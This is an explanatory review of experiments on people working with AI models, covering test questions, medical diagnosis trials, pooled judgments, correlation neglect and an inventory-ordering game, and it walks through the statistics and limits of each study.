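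The estimated gains were largest on the hardest questions and for people with the lowest solo ability. The variance in ability between people was 59% smaller with a chatbot than without one, partly because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve. Riedl and Weidmann found nobody whom either model clearly made worse on average, but they had so few answers per person that they could easily have missed such people.

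People's ability to answer questions alone was related to their ability to answer them with AI, but the two were different. A model with two abilities per person predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 in the main analysis and 0.64 in a subsample with six solo answers per person. The higher figure probably deserves more weight because solo ability was measured better in the subsample, and it suggests that the two abilities are less separate than the main analysis indicates.

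Ability with AI might consist partly of theory of mind, meaning reasoning about what someone else knows or intends. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model score people's messages for signs of it. People with higher scores tended to do better with the chatbot, and the link between scores and results alone was significantly weaker. The evidence for this difference is thin, since its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.26 in the main analysis and includes zero under some other statistical assumptions. Riedl and Weidmann also acknowledge that the scores, because they come from the messages, may partly reflect clear, well-specified requests.

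### Did practice or tiredness affect the comparison?

Everyone worked alone before using a chatbot, so practice could have inflated the measured gain from AI, and fatigue could have reduced it.

Riedl and Weidmann checked their main estimates with 3,056 additional answers that the answer-first group gave alone during the second part of the experiment. They fitted a model with separate effects for the first solo answers, the later solo answers and the answers with a chatbot. People did slightly worse alone in the second part than in the first. Riedl and Weidmann interpret this as tiredness and conclude that their main estimates slightly understate the benefit of AI.

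This makes a large practice effect unlikely. Tiredness is a less certain explanation for the slight decline, because people in this group knew they could answer the same question again with the chatbot a moment later. They may have tried less hard the first time, in which case the decline would not mean that the main estimates are too low.

### Do the gains go beyond copying the model?

To test whether people were only copying the model, Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions it usually got wrong by itself, where copying should bring no gain. People still did better on these questions with the chatbot, by 0.80 units on the ability scale (0.59 to 1.01), enough to raise a 50% chance of a right answer to 69%. On questions the model could solve, the gain was 1.40 units, enough to raise a 50% chance to 80%. People who gained more on one kind of question also tended to gain more on the other.

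However, this analysis again used the single-letter test to decide which questions the model could solve. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time when it had to reply with one letter and 85% when it could write freely. Many of the questions counted as unsolvable must therefore have been solvable in a normal conversation, and people could have gained on those by copying the chatbot's answer.

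The answer-first group's results also give some evidence of whether people could tell when to trust the model. In 1,395 cases, the person's first answer was right and the model was classed as wrong, or the reverse. Someone who ignored the content of the answers and kept their own, say, 70% of the time would keep 70% of their right answers and adopt 30% of the model's right answers, and the two rates would add up to 100%. The actual rates added up to 147%, so people seem to have had some ability to choose. Here too, some cases may be misclassified, because a chatbot that the single-letter test classed as wrong may have confirmed the person's right answer in the conversation.

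Riedl and Weidmann's best evidence comes from an analysis that uses the free-text scores and covers cases where a person and the model would each probably get a question wrong alone. In these cases, the hybrids did 4.6 points (0.9 to 8.1) better than expected from always following whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

They also compared the hybrids with perfect selection, which means choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it. If a person has a 30% chance of being right and the model an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, so perfect selection would be right 44% of the time. For people whose ability with AI was one standard deviation above average, the estimate was 7.0 points above the perfect-selection limit (0.2 to 13.5). This would mean that the conversation sometimes produced correct answers that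 neither would have reached alone.

But the limit assumes one answer from the model, and a conversation can contain several. With two independent attempts by the model, the limit in the example rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8² = 55%, and with three to 64%. Extra attempts could therefore raise the limit by more than the 7-point excess. The true limit would be lower if the model tends to repeat its errors. ChatBench contains 50 free-text answers from each model to almost every question, enough to calculate how well a majority vote does.

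Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in the right answer to questions that the model got right in fewer than 10% of its free-text attempts. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 49% of these conversations, and Llama in 43%. The model started with a wrong or unclear answer and later reached the right one in only about 10% of the conversations, so repeated asking probably explains only a small part of these successes. In the rest, the person's first message may have drawn out a better answer than the standard question did, or the person may have known the answer or guessed it.

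There is reasonably good evidence that people do more than copy the model's answers, and weaker evidence that people and the model together solve problems neither could solve alone. Both findings are compatible with the overall loss with GPT-4o, because people may add something on the few questions where the model is weak and lose more on the many where it is strong.

### One-way advice compared with conversation

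Riedl and Weidmann applied a version of their method to an experiment that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, to see whether it would find the same pattern without a conversation. The experiment's 1,621 participants gave 65,840 answers. They judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Some worked alone, while others first saw an AI system's answer, its confidence and an explanation, but could not ask it anything.

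| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Perfect selection | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Change where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

The hybrids beat both people and the AI on all three tasks, but by less than perfect selection would have. Perfect selection means taking the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise doing as well as people do alone. On the book reviews, where people did better than the AI, perfect selection would have scored 9.2 points higher than people alone. The hybrids scored 3.5 points higher, or 38% of the possible gain. They achieved 36% of the possible gain on the beer reviews and 21% on the LSAT questions.

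All of the gain came from questions the AI got right. It was wrong on 23 questions, and on every one of them people did worse with its advice than without it. A less accurate AI, with the same gains and losses per question, could therefore have left people worse off than if they had received no advice.

Riedl and Weidmann also asked whether the hybrids would still have won with different questions of the same kind. The original analysis treated the questions as fixed, so its error margins covered only variation between people. In the reanalysis, which treats the questions as a sample from a larger set, the hybrids' estimated lead over the better of people and AI was 3.6 points on the book reviews (1.0 to 6.6) and 4.8 points on the beer reviews (1.0 to 7.2). On the LSAT it was 4.2 points, but the interval ran from −2.1 to 9.9. The AI was wrong on 7 of only 20 LSAT questions, so a few different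 questions could have changed the result, even with more participants.

The contrast between ChatBench and Bansal and colleagues' experiment has been taken as evidence that conversation itself produces gains. People with a chatbot improved even on questions the model failed alone, while people with fixed advice always did worse when the AI was wrong. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments used different tasks and AI systems, and they defined failure differently. Bansal and colleagues counted the AI as wrong when participants saw a wrong answer. ChatBench counted it as wrong when the model failed a separate test, so participants may well have seen a right answer. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to a conversation or to a single fixed answer from the same model.

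### Larger, smaller and newer models

ChatBench also shows that the choice of model can matter much less once a person is involved. GPT-4o led Llama by 23 points when the models answered in free text on their own, but by only 6 to 9 points when people used them. The gap shrank partly because people were more likely to correct Llama's mistakes than GPT-4o's, and partly because people using GPT-4o failed to get many answers that it could have given them.

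*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (a rough measure of model size). The 112 participants, divided about equally between the models, answered nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages that resemble the user's question and passes them to the model. In this study, the program selected five of 2,497 passages.

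People working with an assistant scored significantly higher than the same assistant answering each question once, whatever the model's size. They did better with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models than with the smallest one. Their scores with the two larger models did not differ significantly, but with fewer than 40 people per model and nine questions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

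The advantage over the assistant alone is also hard to interpret. The assistant alone had one attempt and five passages, while participants could reword a question, which might bring up better passages, and read the manual themselves. They reported using the manual, alone or with the assistant, for about a third of their answers. Froma and colleagues did not test people with only the manual, so the experiment cannot show augmentation or synergy. It does show that the result of one automatic query is a poor estimate of what someone can achieve with the same assistant.

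People did not always catch the assistant's mistakes. The question with the lowest scores asked how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle of 360 degrees, when turning around takes only 180. Many participants missed the error even when the reply mentioned 360 degrees.

A small experiment in *OmniScientist* (2025), a paper on AI systems for scientific research, used the newer GPT-5. Ten participants with PhD-level training worked on ten computer science questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI. Each person answered five questions alone and five with the model, and each question was answered five times each way. People working with GPT-5 did better than both people alone and GPT-5 alone, which got none of the questions right.

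This appears to be synergy with a much stronger model than those in ChatBench, but the result comes from only ten people and ten questions. The researchers also selected the questions, so the model's score of zero may not be typical even of this exam. GPT-5 also got more attempts in the hybrid setup. In each round it had to propose three different lines of reasoning or partial results, and the person could pick one or send comments before the next round.

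In one published conversation, the question was about two people choosing whether to rest, cycle or run, and asked for the expected payoff to one of them. Working alone, GPT-5 answered 0. In the hybrid mode, the program asked GPT-5 for three approaches, and its first reply contained the right answer, 5/8, before the participant had typed anything. The participant asked it to explain and check its approach, then submitted 5/8. The participant may have helped by choosing between the proposals, but the researchers could have given GPT-5 the same request for three approaches without a person.

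## Medical diagnosis with pooled answers and with a chatbot

In medicine, researchers have tested both pooling separate answers and talking with a chatbot. In the largest pooling study, mixed groups beat both doctors and models. In most of the chatbot trials that also tested the model alone, the model did better than the people using it.

### How to combine ranked lists of diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each case describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Doctors had already submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its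 five most likely diagnoses in order. The doctors and the models did not see each other's answers.

Doctors and models often use different words for the same disease, so the researchers translated every answer into SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that gives each concept a number and lists its synonyms. A program standardised spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked for an entry with exactly the same words. It found one for 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the others, it chose the entry closest in meaning, as judged by a language model trained on medical text. "Chlamydia infection" became "Chlamydial infection", for example. On answers that the first method had matched, the second method gave the same result 99.4% of the time, but the answers that needed the second method had less standard wording and were probably harder to match.

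Each diagnosis then collected points from everyone who had listed it:

Points from one doctor or model = weight ÷ rank on that list

Here is an invented case with one doctor and two models:

| | Doctor (weight 1) | Model A (weight 1.5) | Model B (weight 1.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 2nd: 0.50 | 2nd: 0.75 | 1st: 1.20 | 2.45 |
| Heart failure | not listed | 1st: 1.50 | not listed | 1.50 |
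| Pneumonia | 1st: 1.00 | not listed | 3rd: 0.40 | 1.40 |

Pulmonary embolism comes top of the combined list, although only one of the three put it first.

The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 50 different splits. Each member starts with a weight of 1. After each training case, the members who were right gain weight equal to the fraction of the group that was wrong. In a group of three, a member who alone gets a case right gains 2/3, two who get it right gain 1/3 each, and if all three are right, none gains weight. The procedure therefore favours members who are right when others are wrong. All doctors shared one weight, because many had answered too few cases for a reliable weight of their own. Even with equal weights, mixed groups generally did better than single doctors and single models.

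### What each doctor and model added

The table counts an answer as right if the correct diagnosis is anywhere in the top five.

| Who answered | Correct diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|
| One doctor | 51% |
| Five doctors, pooled | 78% |
| One model | 46% to 66%, depending on the model |
| Five models, pooled | More than the best single model |
| One doctor and one model, pooled | More than either, but at most 66% to 76% |
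| Five doctors and one model, pooled | More than the five doctors, but at most 82% to 85% |

The upper limit on a group's score is the share of cases in which at least one member listed the correct diagnosis. The best model missed it in 34% of cases, and a single doctor listed it in 30% of those. Both therefore missed it in about 0.34 × 0.70 = 24% of cases, so combining their lists could not have scored above about 76%.

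Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, but adding one doctor improved the results of all five. The weakest model gained the most and the strongest gained the least. Adding even the weakest model, which did worse than the average doctor, usually improved a group of doctors slightly. Adding one of the two best models improved a group more than adding another doctor did.

Pooling models helped less when only the first diagnosis on the list counted. By that measure, the five models together did about as well as the best of them alone. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities would gain more from pooling than one who wants a single answer.

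In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, says the aim is to complement people, not replace them. The results support this for the models of early 2024. But the best model gained least from a doctor's help, so doctors might add much less to the far stronger models of late 2026. Zöller and colleagues also think hospitals would probably see smaller gains than they found, because the platform's editors choose cases partly for their educational value and may leave out many very common, straightforward ones.

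### Why it helps to make different mistakes

Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The most they could achieve together depends on how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Here e is each judge's error rate, 0.2, and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of cases.

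| Error correlation | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Accuracy if the right one always prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The same calculation, adapted for unequal error rates, gives an error correlation of about 0.3 between a single doctor and the best model in Zöller and colleagues' study. Both missed the diagnosis in 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. Some correlation is inevitable because some cases are hard for everyone. The models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong, which helps explain why a doctor could improve the results of a more accurate model.

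The last column of the table assumes that someone can always tell which judge is right, but in practice people have to guess when the judges disagree. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement gives an accuracy of 64% + 16% = 80% in the first row and 72% + 8% = 80% in the second. If two judges are equally good and only their yes-or-no answers are available, pooling doesn't improve accuracy, however different their errors are. Settling disagreements better than chance requires some other information.

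*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied cancer diagnosis and combined people's separate answers into committees of three. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and the committees' majority vote was right 70.5% of the time. The vote would have been right 75.6% of the time if the members' errors had been independent, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the possible gain. AI assistance during the task made the remaining errors more diverse, even though people shared the same assistant.

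Open-ended questions also help, because there are many ways to be wrong. The edition of SNOMED CT that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders. If a doctor and a model name the same one without consulting each other, they are less likely to both be wrong than if they had agreed on a yes-or-no question. Points for wrong diagnoses are spread over many disorders, so the right one can accumulate the most.

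### Weighting answers by confidence

Judges can also report how sure they are. Suppose each of the two judges is right in 95% of the cases where they are sure and 65% of the cases where they are unsure. If each is sure half the time, each is right in 80% of cases overall. If one judge's certainty is unrelated to the other's, at least one is sure in three-quarters of cases. Following the surer judge, and tossing a coin when they are equally sure, gives the right answer in 95% of those cases and 65% of the rest, or 87.5% overall.

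That is a useful gain, although well below the 96% limit for independent errors. The gain disappears if both judges are always sure about the same cases, because the rule then has no surer judge to follow. It also disappears if people feel just as sure when they are wrong as when they are right.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this idea on predictions about neuroscience. They showed 171 experts two versions of a study's summary, one with the real results and one that GPT-4 had altered, and asked which was real and how confident they were. Three Llama 2 models chose the version whose wording they found more predictable, and the size of the difference served as their confidence. For one person and one model, the formula was:

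Evidence for the first version = constant + (person's weight × person's confidence) + (model's weight × model's confidence)

Confidence counts as positive if the person or model chose the first version and negative if they chose the second. A computer learns the weights from other questions, so a person or model whose confidence poorly predicts accuracy gets a low weight. If the person contributes +0.6, the model contributes −1.0 and the constant is zero, the evidence is −0.4, which corresponds to a 40% chance that the first version is real, so the rule picks the second.

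The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved all seven combinations of one, two or three models. Yáñez and colleagues chose questions and models to keep the gap between people and machines small, and they acknowledge that a person would add less to a much stronger model. Pooling can also fail, as it did with forecasts about start-ups.

Zöller and colleagues didn't ask for confidence ratings, but a diagnosis's position on a ranked list is a rough substitute. They also suggest a cheaper procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second doctor answers only if the first doctor is unsure or disagrees with the models. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares such a tree with giving people AI advice with explanations, and concludes that combining independent judgments makes human-AI decisions more accurate.

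### Trials with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work on up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored each doctor's three leading diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial took place in late 2023, when 14 of the 50 doctors had used a large language model at most once, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

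*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same format and scoring with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. The system gave its own assessment and commented on where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Some doctors consulted it from the start, and others only after answering the case alone.

In the largest trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom took the role of the patient in medical scenarios. They named the conditions that might be responsible and chose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Others could use any source they normally used at home, and most of them chose a search engine or a trusted health website. The trial ran from August to October 2024.

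A more recent trial tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, for *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Doctors in the AI group first answered alone and then saw the model's suggestions, but could not ask it questions.

| Trial and model | What was scored | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
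|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, custom GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bean and colleagues, three models | Naming a relevant condition | Under 48% | Under 34.5% | 91% to 99% |
| Bean and colleagues, three models | Choosing the level of care | About 43% | Up to 44% | 49% to 65% |
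| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | Right diagnosis in the top three | 37% | 57.5% | 77% |

Everett and colleagues report 90% for the AI alone in their summary but 87% in their detailed results. The 48% for Bean and colleagues' control group is an upper limit. It is calculated from their finding that the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

The table shows clear augmentation in two of the four trials and synergy in none. Members of the public were worse at naming a relevant condition with a chatbot than with their usual sources.

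### What the model alone received

In Goh and colleagues' trial, the model alone had a considerable advantage because it received the complete case and a prompt that the researchers had refined over several versions, while the doctors had to write their own prompts. The model's score also rests on only three runs through six cases, and its estimated 16-point lead over doctors without AI has an interval from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in how to write prompts might have helped the doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the trial did not test this explanation or the others proposed, such as doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

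In a trial by Everett and colleagues, this advantage shrank to between 2 and 8 points, depending on the workflow and on which score for the AI is correct, and it was no longer statistically significant. They showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the chat and scored the AI on its first replies to doctors who consulted it from the start, so the model alone and the doctors using it had the same information and the same expert-written instructions. The smaller gap suggests that much of the earlier one came from how doctors used the chatbot, although the two trials also differed in their doctors and graders.

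Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenario and the exact questions, without a specially developed prompt. Participants decided for themselves what to tell the chatbot. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition.

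The first loss came largely from missing information, as with the test questions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what was needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

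The second loss arose when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The scoring may have exaggerated the gap between people and models because it favoured longer lists. An answer counted as right if it included at least one relevant condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty.

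Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did with the same chatbots. A developer who relied on the simulation would have badly overestimated how much the chatbots help.

In the kidney trial nobody had to write a prompt, so the doctors could lose points only by handling the suggestions badly. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctors corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases and kept the wrong one in 93. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. These doctors would have done better to trust the model more, but that is not true everywhere. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

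The size of the gain in the kidney trial depends on the comparison. Doctors in the AI group scored 25.4% before they saw the AI's suggestions and 57.5% afterwards, a gain of 32 points. Doctors in the group without AI scored 37.2%, so the gain over them was only 20 points. The AI group's first score may have been low by chance, or because its doctors tried less hard knowing that help was coming. The 20-point estimate is safer, although the gain might have been smaller if the control group had been able to look things up.

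### Larger gains on paper than with patients

In several newer trials, people diagnosed written cases much more accurately with a language model than without one. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, from March 2026, students with a model got 77.5% of their leading diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested doctors in a lower-middle-income country who had first taken a course on using AI. Bentegeac and colleagues cite its scores as 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without. The course may be one reason these doctors gained so much more than Goh and colleagues' did, but every doctor in the later trial took it, so the trial cannot show how much it contributed.

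Results also depend on the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care rather than diagnose them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case.

The evidence from real patients is less encouraging. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers who treated these patients to work with or without a language model built into the medical records system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, but the interval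 ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

Failures were so rare that even much better diagnosis could have prevented few of them within two weeks. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the gains on written cases, which are usually chosen to be difficult, but it suggests that we can infer little from those gains about the health of ordinary patients.

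### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong by treating a model's agreement as independent confirmation. In an invented example, a doctor considers whether a patient has pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray counts for it (+2), while the absence of fever (−1.5) and a normal blood test (−1) count against it. The total is −0.5, so the doctor decides against pneumonia. An AI that has seen only the X-ray then gives a score of +2. If the doctor adds this to the total, the result is +1.5 and the decision changes, but only because the shadow has been counted twice.

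Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analysed its effect on numerical estimates, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper from MIT published in November, extended the analysis to yes-or-no decisions. In their theory, the person and the AI each hold a number of equally informative clues. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who neglects the overlap completely adds the AI's evidence to their own, multiplied by their trust in the AI, t. Their accuracy is then:

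Alone: Φ(√(H / 2))

With the AI: Φ((H + tA) / √(2 × (H + t²A + 2tAλ)))

H is the amount of evidence the person has, A is the amount the AI has, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns a score into a probability. The term 2tAλ is the penalty for double counting, which grows with both the AI's evidence and the overlap.

The table applies these formulas to a person who is right 80% of the time alone, already has 90% of the AI's clues, and gives the AI full weight (t = 1). The last column is for a person who instead weights their own evidence and the AI's optimally.

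| AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| 67.4% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| 77.4% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| 80.0% | 80.6% | 80.6% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 60.5% to 67.4%, the accuracy of the person who ignores the overlap between their clues and the AI's falls from 79.3% to 79.0%. The better AI has more clues, but the person already has nine in ten of them, and counting those twice does more harm than the few new ones do good. If the AI improves further, the benefit of the new clues eventually outweighs that harm. Someone who allows for the overlap never loses accuracy by looking at the AI's answer, but gains almost nothing from a weak AI. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, ignoring the overlap does no harm because equal weights are best either way.

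In this example, accuracy would fall by at most about 1.4 points even if the person already had all of the AI's clues, unless the person also trusted the AI too much. The theory predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − t/2, which is half of the AI's clues at full trust (t = 1) and a larger share at lower trust. Trusting the AI too little can therefore protect people who neglect overlap, but they also gain less from a strong AI.

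Kong and colleagues applied the theory to the answer-first participants in ChatBench, the experiment with test questions, using only cases where the chatbot had recommended a definite answer. They estimated that people gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved (t = 0.285). At that level of trust, the overlap would do harm only if it exceeded 86%, and they estimated it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. They also ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely, but could not measure precisely how much of it people noticed.

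Participants lost points mainly by relying too little on the better model, GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that a more accurate assistant makes decisions worse. When they and GPT-4o disagreed, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it about 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below the model's own 88.4%. A similar rule for Llama would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because people could judge its reasoning and the rule could not. The estimate of trust may also be too low, because Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over as many as 50 attempts, which participants could not know.

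Overlap might be larger in medicine, where a doctor and a model often read the same scan or notes. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study of radiologists who gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its correlation with their own. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both.

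A chatbot's answer can also come to overlap with the doctor's during the conversation. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but when it had already seen the doctor's diagnoses, its analysis seemed to follow them. A doctor who takes such a reply as a second opinion may only be getting their own opinion back. For cases where the AI agrees with a radiologist's mistaken diagnosis, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a possible remedy in which the software displays the AI's uncertainty and prompts the radiologist to look for other evidence.

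## Inventory orders and start-up forecasts

Two business studies from February 2026 reached opposite results. In an inventory game, people who had a language model's advice earned more than people without it and more than the model alone. In a tournament on start-up funding, combining the best person's forecasts with the best model's did worse than using the model's forecasts alone.

### The ordering task

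Baek and colleagues had players manage the stock of one item of clothing at a time. In each period, a player sees the current stock, pending orders, past demand, the date and a description of the product, then decides how many units to order. Deliveries then arrive and customers buy. Unsold units carry over to the next period at a storage cost, and if the stock runs out, the remaining sales are lost.

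Profit = (margin per unit × units sold) − (storage cost per unit × units left over)

A player's score is their total profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over, and a loss counts as zero. A score of 0.5 therefore means the player earned half of this maximum, which no real seller could reach.

Players ordered three products. Swimwear arrived immediately, and blazers took one period. Trousers also took one period, but each order had a 25% chance of never arriving, and players could discover this only by noticing that the order was missing.

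A classical ordering algorithm fed every condition in the experiment. It sets a target for the stock on hand and on its way, and orders the difference:

Target = (1 + L) × average demand + z × √(1 + L) × standard deviation of demand

L is the promised delivery time in periods, and z is a safety factor that rises as running out becomes more costly relative to storage. Suppose demand averages 100 units per period with a standard deviation of 25, delivery takes one period, and the profit margin on a unit is four times its storage cost, which gives a z of 0.84. The target is then 200 + 0.84 × 1.41 × 25, or about 230 units. A seller with 60 units on hand or on the way is 170 short, but the algorithm orders only 141 because it caps each order at one period's average demand plus a safety margin (100 + 1.645 × 25).

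The algorithm assumes that demand has no trend or seasonal pattern and that every order arrives. In one test without people, it recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in transit. Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked out that several shipments were lost, estimated that 390 units were actually in transit, and ordered 210.

### Five ways to place an order

The 69 participants played in a classroom, and playing did not affect their grades. Some did not finish all three products, which left 187 of a possible 207 sessions. The model was probably Gemini 3 Flash, which Baek and colleagues used for the main results in the rest of their paper.

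| Arrangement | What the person did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Nothing | 0.376 |
| Model with the algorithm's advice | Nothing | 0.482 |
| Mode A | Saw the algorithm's advice and placed the order | 0.466 |
| Mode B | Saw the advice of both the algorithm and the model, with the model's reasons, and placed the order | 0.534 |
| Mode C | Could send the model written guidance every four periods, while the model placed the orders | 0.464 |

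Mode B did best. It beat mode A by 0.068 (standard error 0.019) in a regression that allows for differences between players and between products, and this difference is the gain from adding a language model.

Nobody played without help, so the "person alone" in this experiment had the algorithm's advice. Baek and colleagues defend this as normal in companies, where software already recommends orders. The experiment therefore measures what a language model adds to existing software, not what the two together add to an unaided person.

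### The synergy estimate

To test for synergy, Baek and colleagues took the higher of the mode A average and the model's average for each product, then averaged those values over the three products. The result was 0.4842, slightly above the model's overall average of 0.482, because mode A had the higher average on at least one product.

Synergy = 0.5338 − 0.4842 = 0.0496

0.0496 ÷ 0.4842 = 10.2%

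Players with the model's advice earned about 10% more than the better of the two alternatives. To check whether this could be due to which people happened to take part, the researchers used a bootstrap. They drew a new set of players at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the synergy. They did this 10,000 times, drawing separately within each combination of mode and product. Almost none of the resampled groups showed zero or negative synergy (p = 0.0001).

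The estimate is this precise partly because every player faced the same demand and deliveries for each product. If demand had differed between players, some would have earned more because theirs was steadier, and the researchers would have needed many more players to reach the same precision. For the same reason, *InventoryBench*, a set of 1,320 ordering problems that the same researchers built to test algorithms and models, fixes each problem's demand and deliveries in advance.

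However, the bootstrap varies only the players. It shows that a different class would probably have done better with the model on these three products, but it doesn't test whether the same class would have done so on three others. The tests without people suggest that this limitation matters. When deliveries were reliable, the best arrangement was for the model to forecast demand and the algorithm to calculate the order. When orders could go missing, that arrangement scored 0.218, compared with 0.385 when the model placed the orders itself. The choice of model mattered too, since the algorithm's advice helped Gemini 3 Flash but made almost no difference to GPT-5 Mini.

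### Did individual players gain?

Against the individual baseline, the average gain falls to 0.019 (p = 0.064), with a small loss on one of the three products. If the products are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average product is roughly −0.06 to 0.09. Three products are too few to say whether the typical player would gain on a new one.

An average near zero could hide some people who gained and others who lost. No one played the same product in two modes, so the researchers could not identify who gained, but they could calculate the minimum share of players who did. Suppose 60% of players would score below 0.5 if they used the better of their own method and the model's, while only 35% score below 0.5 in mode B. Then the collaboration must have moved at least 25% of players above 0.5. The researchers used the score at which this gap is largest. With all three products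 pooled, the minimum was 20% of players (15% to 33%), and for each product separately it was between 30% and 60%.

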